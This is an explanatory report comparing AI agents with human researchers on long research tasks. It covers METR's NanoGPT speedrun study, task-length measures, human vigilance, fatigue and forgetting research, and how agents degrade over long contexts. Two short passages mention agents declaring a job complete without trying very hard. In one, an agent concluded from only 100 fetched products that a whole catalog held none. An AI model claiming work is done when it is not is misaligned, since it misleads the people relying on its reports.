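# How AI systems and human researchers compare on long, sustained research tasks

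## What does it mean to compare AI and humans on long research tasks?

Most research takes days or months, and over that time people get tired, lose concentration and forget things. AI systems now do research, mainly in software and machine learning, and they can run through the night. The common conclusion that AI has an advantage on long jobs is hard to check, partly because "long" has several meanings.

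### One research job, done by a person and by an agent

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, or GPUs) and the target, a set score for predicting text that the model has not seen in training. Contestants can change anything else in the training script, such as the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, or the low-level code that runs on the GPUs. In April, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a group that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the contest's history. It counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

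To cut the time by another one percent, now less than a second, a person reads papers, studies the logs of old runs, comes up with an idea, edits the script and trains the model. Usually the idea fails. For a July note on comparing people and agents by cost, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated that each record took about 24 hours of work on average, with a range of 5 to 40, and that most of their time went into ideas that did not work. On one record, a contributor tinkered for about 20 hours before seeing any sign of success. These figures exclude time not tied to a particular record, such as the roughly 500 hours one contributor estimated he had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas.

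METR gave the same job to AI agents. Each agent started from a March 2026 script that trained the model in 85.56 seconds, had 32 GPUs for experiments, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary a little from run to run, so METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight. Because agents often declare a job complete without trying very hard, the software also prompted them to continue until they reached a large limit.

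### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until it stops. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, both in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. The model cannot launch a training run on its own. It needs a harness, the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the model's input.

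In a typical turn of the loop on the speedrun, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools (such as a file editor and a command for starting experiments) and the record of the work so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, perhaps to change one number in the script and start training. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back to the model to start the next turn. The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or the agent reaches a limit on tokens, time or money.

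The model's internal numbers usually stay the same throughout the job, so any information it has on day four about the experiments of day one must be in the text that the harness sends. That text has to fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Five days of edits and logs can easily overflow it. The harness then has to drop older material, summarize it, or keep it in files that the model can reopen.

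Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, warn against confusing three properties: the number of steps a task requires, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. The last depends on the whole system, so an agent with an enormous context window can still begin every session with nothing from the one before. Any comparison with a person therefore tests a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, and any of the three may cause a poor result.

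### Task length, time budget and work spent

A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the AI takes. To measure it, METR pays professionals to do the task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and the task length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person finishes in 4 hours and another in 16, the geometric mean is √(4 × 16) = 8 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 10.

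These conventions affect the estimated task lengths. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, and counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the estimates further. On the other hand, the contractors start each task without knowing the project, and someone who already knew it would often be faster.

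The time budget is the clock time that a person or an agent may use for an attempt. Steps and tokens measure something else again, the amount of work an agent does within that time. Two invented cases show how far apart these quantities can be:

| | Speeding up a slow program | Finding the cause of a rare crash |
|---|---|---|
| Task length (skilled person) | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Agent's clock time | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
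| Agent's steps | 40 | 900 |
| Tokens the agent writes | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |

In the left-hand case, the agent writes most of the new program in one go. In the right-hand case, a person with some experience of such faults finds the answer in the right log before lunch, while the agent reruns the program for a day and a night. The agent spent ninety times as long on the crash as on the new program, but the crash is the shorter task because task length is measured by how long a person needs. When a company announces that its agent "worked for thirty hours", it reports the clock time but not the task length.

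METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. This is why the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, is measured in human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as a measure of difficulty, and it does not measure how long an agent can run.

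Clock time is also only a rough measure of effort, because an agent may spend much of it waiting for experiments to finish. When METR let its speedrun agents run experiments in parallel, they spent about twice as much on the model per hour.

In a long task, each step depends on the earlier ones, as when a programmer fixes a fault and the fix exposes another. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Both kinds of work matter for questions about tiredness, since a person would certainly get tired doing the thousand problems even though each one is short.

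Finally, a researcher can divide a time budget among k separate attempts and keep the best result, a method called best-of-k. For example, 32 hours could go into one long attempt or four attempts of eight hours each. If each eight-hour attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The extra attempts don't help if the agent fails for the same reason every time.

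Someone also has to identify the best attempt. On the speedrun, a clock and a test score are almost enough, although choosing the best of many noisy timings favors lucky runs. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times to reduce the effect of luck. There is no comparable measure for a new explanation of a disease.

### Where the claim comes from

People expected machines to outlast humans at mental work long before today's agents existed. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed how a mind running on a computer, either an upload (a human mind copied into software) or an artificial general intelligence, might outperform a human one. The survey lists faster processing, something like a larger working memory, and freedom from biases that make human reasoning less reliable. It also lists procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue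 and burnout as common human problems, and concludes that a mind without boredom or tiredness "would have a clear advantage over humans". An upload could start each stretch of work from a copy saved while it was fresh, and an artificial general intelligence might be built without boredom.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. Speed comes first, and storage capacity is further down. Tiredness comes up under reliability: "Brains become fatigued after a few hours of work", while microprocessors do not.

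As a claim about hardware, this is hard to dispute, since a chip runs in its thirtieth hour much as it did in its first. But by then an agent is working from a very different text, and the chip's consistency doesn't guarantee that the model will handle that text equally well. Sotala's sentence describes what would follow if a mind did not tire, and leaves open whether any particular system meets that condition. Neither passage gives a figure for how much tiredness impairs a researcher's work. In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher named the wider idea of a decisive machine advantage the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and went through Sotala's evidence for it.

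For present-day agents the claim breaks down into four parts: constant effort, fewer slips, better retention, and the accumulation of these gains.

Constant effort means that an agent works as well late in a job as it did at the start. For example, it would test an idea on day five of the speedrun as carefully as an idea on day one. Researchers can check this by comparing the quality of work at different points in a job, for both agents and people.

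A slip is a mistake in something one knows how to do, such as copying the wrong number from a log or leaving out one of the eight confirmation runs. An agent could keep up the same effort all week and still make more slips than a person every hour. To test this part of the claim, researchers would give both the same routine work and count the slips.

Retention concerns what a researcher still has available after several days, such as which ideas failed and why. A harness can store an exact log of every experiment, which no human memory can match, but the log helps only if the relevant lines reach the model's context window. People forget details but also become more skilled, and the speedrun contributors told METR that their intuitions had improved with practice.

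These gains must accumulate to produce more research. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month over a year. That month may not produce a month's worth of results, though. The same speedrun contributors said that the remaining ideas were becoming fewer and harder to find. METR asks why, if an agent can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000, you couldn't run it twice and get twice the improvement. Running it twice won't double the improvement if the second run can find only what the first already found.

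### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Laboratory studies keep the task fixed and change one thing. To study the vigilance decrement, the decline in a person's detection of rare signals over the course of a watch, psychologists can have someone monitor a screen for two hours and count the signals they miss. With a language model, an experimenter can ask the same question after a short record and after a long one. Experiments like these are the best way to trace a decline to its cause. But the tasks tend to be simple, and a person who misses signals on a screen may still be able to plan a good experiment that evening.

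Benchmarks with human baselines come closest to a direct comparison because they give people and agents the same task, often with the same instructions and tools, but they suit only some kinds of work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a real workplace, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Human data also become scarcer as tasks get longer. In its January note, METR acknowledged that most of its longer tasks had only an estimate of how long a human would take, not a timed human attempt.

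A benchmark that compares scores at one fixed budget can also mislead. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) describes each person and each agent by a function s(x), the score reached for an expenditure of x. Its inverse gives the expenditure needed to reach a given score. A test at a single budget measures only one point on each curve. If the curves cross, the agent scores higher at some budgets and lower at others, so a result from one budget would be accurate but incomplete.

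Public contests such as the speedrun provide a long history of human work on one problem, but METR notes that they omit failed ideas, whether from humans or machines. Four of the speedrun's 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and nobody outside the teams knows how closely the human directed the work or how much computing it took.

Company records cover real projects by people who know them well, on a scale that no outside laboratory can match, but the company decides what to release. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the published report was missing some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The measures companies use can also be a problem.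 Lines of code, for example, are easy to count but, as METR cautions, difficult to convert into research productivity.

Field trials compare researchers who have AI help with researchers who do not, on their own work. METR considers this the ideal comparison, but very difficult to carry out accurately. These trials also measure how a person performs with an agent, which is slightly different from how the agent performs alone. A researcher who checks on an agent every hour may benefit greatly from one that would have gone off track by evening without supervision.

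## How much do tiredness and forgetting cost human researchers?

Psychologists and economists have measured the effects of tiredness on radar operators, schoolchildren, factory workers, judges and nurses, but rarely on researchers. The losses they report range from serious to undetectable, depending on the task, so each figure is a guide only to the parts of research that resemble the task studied.

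### Keeping watch

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected fewer signals as their watch went on, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In the clock test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews that experiment and the 75 years of work that followed. Detection was clearly worse after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In later work, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

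A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognizing them, or just more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations by also counting false alarms. It assumes that each event leaves an impression, that signals leave stronger impressions on average, and that the person reports any event whose impression is above a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average strength of impressions from signals and from non-signals, in standard deviations (a measure of spread). If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

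Suppose someone begins a watch with a hit rate (H) of 84% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 2.3%, so that d′ = 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later, H is 69%. If F has fallen to 0.6%, d′ is still 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3, and the person has only become more cautious. If F is still 2.3%, d′ has fallen to 2.5, and the person has become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Over a hundred non-signals, the two cases differ by only one or two false alarms.

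That is partly why the cause is still in dispute. Most studies up to the 1970s found that people's criterion became stricter, with little loss of sensitivity. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate report recent challenges to that conclusion, because false alarms are so rare in many of the experiments and people may stop looking at the display for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a similar argument, that motivation and effort explain much of the decline. In *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek called the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation an open problem.

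The 0.71 also looks larger because See and colleagues divided each loss by the error term for change over time, which normally leaves out lasting differences between people. Studies that divide by the full spread of ability in a population get smaller figures for the same loss.

Some research chores, such as screening hundreds of abstracts for the few relevant ones or watching an instrument for a rare fault, closely resemble Mackworth's test. But researchers can usually get up, switch to something else or use an alarm instead of watching. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance.

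### Thinking late in the day

School tests are closer to research because they require knowledge and reasoning. In *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016) analyzed about two million tests taken by children aged 8 to 15 in Danish public schools over four school years. The hour of each test depended on the class timetable and when a computer room was free, so it was close to random. The results held when the researchers compared the same child at different hours in different years.

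Students' scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. Two hours with one break would therefore lower scores by only 0.1% of a standard deviation. Six hours without a break would lower them by 5.4%, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The hourly decline was larger for weak students, at 1.3% for those at the 10th percentile. At the top of the range, scores fell by 0.4% an hour and breaks made no difference.

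Researchers have questioned the data in several other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's three authors. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators describe where their data came from, Sievertsen writes that Gino never had access to the raw data for this paper and took no part in the analysis. Anyone with access to Statistics Denmark can rerun the analysis.

If researchers resemble the strongest students, an ordinary working day barely affects their performance on problems of this kind. That is a large assumption, since the subjects were children and the study measured the time of day, not how much work they had already done. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* gives some support from university students, who spent about 125 minutes on a long exam. On two of three exams, they did equally well on the first 50 questions and the second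 50. On the other, they improved from 74% to 79%, though the later questions may have been easier.

### Longer weeks

Researchers often work longer weeks when they have a deadline. The best-known evidence on what the extra hours produce comes from British munitions plants, mostly in 1916. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) found that output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold and more slowly above it. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* gives the figures from the version published in 2015, which used 122 weekly observations. Below 49 hours, 1% more time went with 1% more output, but above 49 hours it went with only 0.17% more. By this estimate, going from 49 to 60 hours adds 22% to working time and about 3.5% to output, and the margin of error includes no gain.

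Pencavel found that output kept rising beyond 48 hours a week, only more slowly, although the World Economic Forum (2016) reported that it "started to fall". The weeks in these records were also extremely long. The committee that collected the data proposed *cutting* hours to between 65 and 67 for men and boys and to 60 for women and girls, according to Quartz's *You really can work longer hours without killing your productivity*. Pencavel's later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), examined whether a long week lowers output in the next one by leaving too little time to recover.

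By contrast, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) found no threshold in 33,123 agent-days at a modern call center, according to soon.works. When the same agent worked 1% longer in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls. Neither study assigned hours at random, so a factory may have run long weeks at times when other conditions also differed.

Neither result gives a limit for researchers, because research findings don't arrive at a steady, countable rate as shells and calls do. The World Economic Forum suggests that the best number of hours for self-directed intellectual work may be lower than for munitions work. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with the munitions records.

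### The dispute over decision fatigue

Researchers also make many decisions in a day, such as which result to trust and which experiment to run next. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people down, so they take easier options as the day goes on. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the most famous evidence for it, from 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards sat in three sessions a day, separated by a snack break and a lunch break. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

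The argument assumes that the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed hearing participants and collected data on 227 more decisions. They found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for legal representation.

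Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, then showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to stop on time will avoid starting a case that looks long, so the last cases before a break will mostly be short, and short cases mostly end in refusal. In Glöckner's simulation, this alone cut the favorable share from well over a third to nearly zero, provided the judge had some idea of how long the next case would take. Without that, the way Danziger and colleagues trimmed their data still produced a drop, but only of roughly 15%.

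The size of the original effect, which Glöckner converts to 1.96 standard deviations, was a reason to doubt it. Danziger and colleagues had tentatively suggested mental depletion as the mechanism. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion with a total of 2,142 participants, they found an effect of 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Later court studies found much smaller effects of fatigue. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found that release rates in a large American city declined modestly before lunch and dinner and did not recover after the meal. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (2024) covers two years of traffic cases in an Arkansas county. Judges there dismissed fewer charges late in a session at arraignments (first hearings), but not at trials.

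The most careful test comes from a Swedish medical advice line. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift and nurses starting the afternoon shift take calls from the same queue in near-random order. On average, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. If decision fatigue matters, the morning nurses should give their usual ratings more often and, out of caution, rate more cases as urgent.

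The nurses' urgency ratings hardly rose with fatigue. Over 9,648 calls, the increase was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10, and a comparison of calls before and after breaks pointed slightly the other way. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this rise, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue, mainly to different kinds of calls arriving at different hours.

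The study does not measure whether the ratings were correct. A tired nurse could rate some cases too high and others too low without changing the average, and the nurses had software to guide them. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, from January 2026, includes a finance study that did measure accuracy. Across 605,835 earnings forecasts, analysts became less accurate as they issued more in a day. Forecasting is a fair stand-in for research judgment, although analysts with more forecasts to make also have less time for each. An effect as large as the one in the parole study now looks very unlikely, but a small one remains possible, particularly for people who are rushed.

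### Forgetting and relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting in 1879 and 1880 by learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. He calculated savings, the share of the original effort saved when relearning a list. If a list takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, the savings are 5/25, or 20%. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), with Dros, then 22, as the only subject. He spent 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of 104 syllables each.

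| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus, savings in time | Dros, savings in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 42% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 34% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 27% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 24% |
| 6 days | 25% | 18% |
| 31 days | 21% | 9% |

Most of the loss comes in the first hour, and forgetting then slows. Dros's low final figure may partly reflect the schedule, because he had to learn all the lists for the 31-day test near the beginning. Practice doesn't seem to change how fast people forget very much. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, people who heard a tune more often remembered it better at every delay but forgot it at the same rate.

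Nonsense syllables are a harsh test of memory. A researcher remembers a failed experiment along with the reason for it, and usually returns to it within a month. The forgetting curve is a better guide to how quickly researchers forget isolated details, such as which of six settings produced the odd result last Tuesday.

### Notes, colleagues and slips

Researchers can record many such details in a notebook. Ebbinghaus found it too distracting to count his repetitions while learning, so he worked them out from the elapsed time. German researchers who repeated his experiment kept count by moving beads along a chain, and Dros did so by pressing a key. But notes contain only what someone chose to record. Ebbinghaus gave exact dates only for his short intervals, so Murre and Dros could not work out how many other lists he had learned during the long ones. That number might have explained why he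 remembered more than Dros after a month.

Colleagues fill some of these gaps. Nurses on the Swedish advice line consulted a co-worker or an outside expert on 18% of calls. But colleagues' knowledge helps only if it reaches others. The German replication appeared without an English abstract, and Murre and Dros found that no international journal had ever cited it in English.

Other people also catch slips, sometimes very late. In the 1970s the psychologist Michael Posner redrew a graph on vigilance without distinguishing the data from two separate experiments, and Klein and Feltmate corrected it in 2025. Murre and Dros left the six-day interval out of their abstract, and they describe a column as savings in time when it contains savings in repetitions, which run from 47% down to 4%. Neither of these small slips affects their conclusion, but anyone who copied that column into a new analysis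 would be using the wrong numbers.

Cases like these show that careful people make such mistakes in published work, but not how often. Measuring an error rate requires checking many people's work on the same task against a known answer, as in evidence reviews where people and AI systems extract data from the same papers.

### What people gain from time

Performance also improves with practice. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that people detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms as they practiced from one day to the next. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained that a change in caution can't produce both effects, so the observers must have become better at telling signals from noise. Dros worked through 33 practice lists before the experiment so that his growing skill would not distort the results.

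Sleep may help people remember. Dros saved more after a day than after nine hours, as the table shows, and so did one of the two German subjects. Murre and Dros conclude that the forgetting curve most probably jumps upward at 24 hours, and some researchers attribute the jump to sleep. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four subjects in all and Ebbinghaus's own figures show no jump. Waking rest may also help. *Post-Learning Offline Pauses Support Consolidation Beyond the Mind-Wandering State*, a 2026 study, reports that pauses after learning help to fix the material in memory. The evidence that breaks help people have new ideas is weaker. Sievertsen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that they do, but their own data concern test scores.

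Weeks of practice don't guarantee progress. Dros took around half an hour to learn a list, and over 75 days of testing that time rose by 2.67 seconds a day, or about 200 seconds in total. Murre and Dros suspect fatigue or interference from earlier lists. The lists were meaningless, so learning one didn't make the next easier.

A research project is different in this respect, because knowing why one idea failed helps in choosing the next. The contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun said their intuitions had improved in this way. For a rested researcher who can take breaks and change tasks, the losses within a day are probably small, except during long stretches of monitoring. The gains over several weeks are probably larger, if the work builds on itself and the researcher has time to recover. None of these studies followed researchers through a whole project, so the size of those gains is uncertain.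 The closest substitute is to give people eight hours or more on one problem and see how far they get.

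## Does an AI system's work get worse as it goes on?

A language model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, stay fixed during a job, so the model doesn't tire and need rest like a radar operator at the end of a watch. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. The same text produces the same probabilities however long the model has been running. Two runs can still differ because the choice of token is partly random, but this randomness doesn't increase over time.

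The text the model reads changes as the agent works, because each turn of the agent's loop adds to the record of the work. Some of that record is irrelevant to the current step, some is out of date, and some may be wrong. The files the agent has edited also change, and the later steps may be harder than the early ones. Any of these could explain why an agent does worse on day four than on day one.

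### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether length alone makes a model's work worse, using a task in which no step is harder than the one before. The model is given both the knowledge and the plan, so it only has to execute them. The knowledge is a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model receives one word of the plan, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

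Suppose "river" is worth 12, "stone" −5 and "chair" 30. The correct running totals are 12, 7 and 37. A model that reports 12, 8 and 38 has made one mistake, on the second turn. The third turn counts as correct because 38 is 30 more than 8. Turn accuracy is the share of turns with a correct update, even if the previous total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of attempts with no mistakes so far.

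Sinha and colleagues ran the task on seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion weights, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would complete 15 turns without a mistake in about 86% of attempts.

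Small errors add up on any long task, but in tests by Sinha and colleagues, the models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the additions got no harder. When the researchers tested the lookups and the additions separately, accuracy stayed close to perfect over many turns. It fell slowly when a model had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when it also had to look the numbers up.

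### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

By turn 100, the record is longer than at turn 1 and contains more wrong answers. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers. If accuracy still drops by turn 100 when every past answer is correct, the length of the record must be the cause. The researchers also made more of the past answers wrong while keeping the length the same, so any further drop must come from the errors.

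Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a history with no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context.

Larger models performed much better on long tasks. Three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

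Sinha and colleagues hypothesize that the effect arises because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is quite likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a new task from a few correct examples in its instructions. The experiment shows the effect but does not establish its cause.

Thinking before answering removed the effect in the models the researchers tested. The thinking versions of Qwen3, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out reasoning before each answer, were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because the training rewards correct answers over plausible continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn more independently. In the reasoning that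 the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Simpler remedies helped less. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck the total each time helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

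An agent with a calculator would avoid this problem, and adding numbers is very different from research, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates. In a real task, self-conditioning is difficult to distinguish from sound reasoning based on an early false conclusion, which would make a person fail too. The running-total task avoids this ambiguity because turn accuracy doesn't count a wrong starting total as a new error.

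### Loops, lost instructions and repeated work

Web agents show more obvious faults. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They also left the browser on the last unrelated site.

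GPT-4.1 completed 44% of the tasks without the insertions and under 3% at 150,000 tokens. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 46% to 21%. Agents often continued with the most recent unrelated task, for example looking for restaurants on Yelp when asked for a map of a theme park.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each got stuck in loops in more than 40% of their attempts, repeating an action that had no effect until they ran out of steps. Instructions to recognize a loop and try something else often didn't get them out. However, Chung and colleagues found no clear trend in the types of error as the context grew, so looping may be a general weakness of these agents rather than a result of long work. The agents also hadn't done the unrelated tasks themselves, so the test is closer to returning to a job after a long interruption than to working on it all day.

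*Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) attributes the decline to the raw code of web pages, most of which is irrelevant to the task. Every page an agent opens adds more of this code to its context, and the agent can lose track of its original goal long before the context window is full. If that is right, a harness that passed on less of each page would delay the decline without any change to the model.

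Coding agents held up better in a larger test. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 8,000 software scenarios of up to 50 turns each. The projects ranged from 10,000 to a million tokens, and the harness summarized older material as the context window filled. Average comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 for projects of every size. The score combines checks such as whether names are consistent and imports lead to real files, so a steady score doesn't mean the programs still worked.

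The logs did show agents wasting more effort after about 12 turns, when they increasingly reread files, repeated failed commands almost unchanged and wrote summaries that added nothing. Qiu and colleagues did not count how often this happened, and difficult tasks probably produce both longer sessions and more repetition. They measured a decline in efficiency, while comprehension leveled off, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites the finding as an accelerating loss of performance.

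Rereading a file is sometimes sensible. An agent may read a file on turn 10, change it on turn 40 and need it again on turn 90, when the agent's history contains both versions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* that nothing in this history marks which version is current. An agent that guesses wrong works from outdated contents or repeats work that was still valid. They use a program to keep a list of what the agent has read, changed and tried. They conclude that agents need an explicit account of their work more than they need a shorter history.

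Some faults are harder to spot than a loop because they produce no error message. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find every product meeting certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and concluded that the whole catalog had none. As the context grew, models also retrieved correct values but later used distorted versions of them when reasoning or writing code. In research, the first fault would be a false negative result and the second a wrong number in an analysis.

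### When the requirements arrive gradually

Researchers rarely have a full specification at the start of a project. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested how much lacking one hurts the work of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, by having them implement the methods of 20 recent machine learning papers. The agent received either the whole paper at once or about 60 requests that revealed the method bit by bit, with some details arriving after the fortieth request.

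The final code was more faithful to the paper when the agent had everything at the start than when it received information gradually, on 16 of the 20 papers for Claude Code and 14 for Codex. The clearest difference was in how well the parts fitted together. With everything at the start, 30% of the reusable code from early modules appeared in the finished system for Claude Code and 29% for Codex. With gradual disclosure, the share fell to 15% for both, because the agents had bypassed their earlier work or written it again. Gradual disclosure also made individual components less accurate for Claude Code, but their accuracy hardly changed for Codex.

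Missing information doesn't seem to be the main cause of this, although on average the requests stated only two-thirds of a paper's components without ambiguity. When Yan and colleagues also gave Claude Code a separate, continually updated brief on the project's design decisions and code layout, the brief recovered 90% of the loss, so most of what the agent needed must already have been in the session. The study examined only the finished code, so it can't show when the work began to go wrong. It also had no human programmers, who might well produce patchwork code too after 60 piecemeal requests.

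### How this differs from human fatigue

| | Tired person | Agent with a long record |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Time on task, lack of rest, perhaps falling motivation | Length and content of the context, including earlier errors |
| Onset | Usually 20 to 35 minutes into a monotonous watch, much less clear in varied work | After some amount of text, however long it took to produce |
| Effect of a pause | Often restores performance | None |
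| Effect of clearing the record | No equivalent | Removes old errors, along with useful information |
| Signs of trouble | Often a feeling of tiredness | None built in, so detection depends on the agent's reasoning or outside feedback |

Elapsed time has very little effect on an agent's work. If an agent waits ten hours for a training run, it resumes from the same text as if the run had taken ten seconds. Reading 300 log files in two minutes could degrade its work more than the wait. In Mackworth's clock test, by contrast, people's performance declined while almost nothing happened.

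An AI system's closest equivalent to rest is a fresh context. Sinha and colleagues found that a Gemma3 model lasted longer at keeping a running total when it could see only its most recent turns. This worked because each new total depends only on the last one, whereas a researcher choosing the next experiment needs to know about the past month's failures. Chung and colleagues had the agent summarize the relevant history before each step, which modestly helped three of their four models at 150,000 tokens. Compaction and memory files also try to shorten the context while keeping the history the agent needs.

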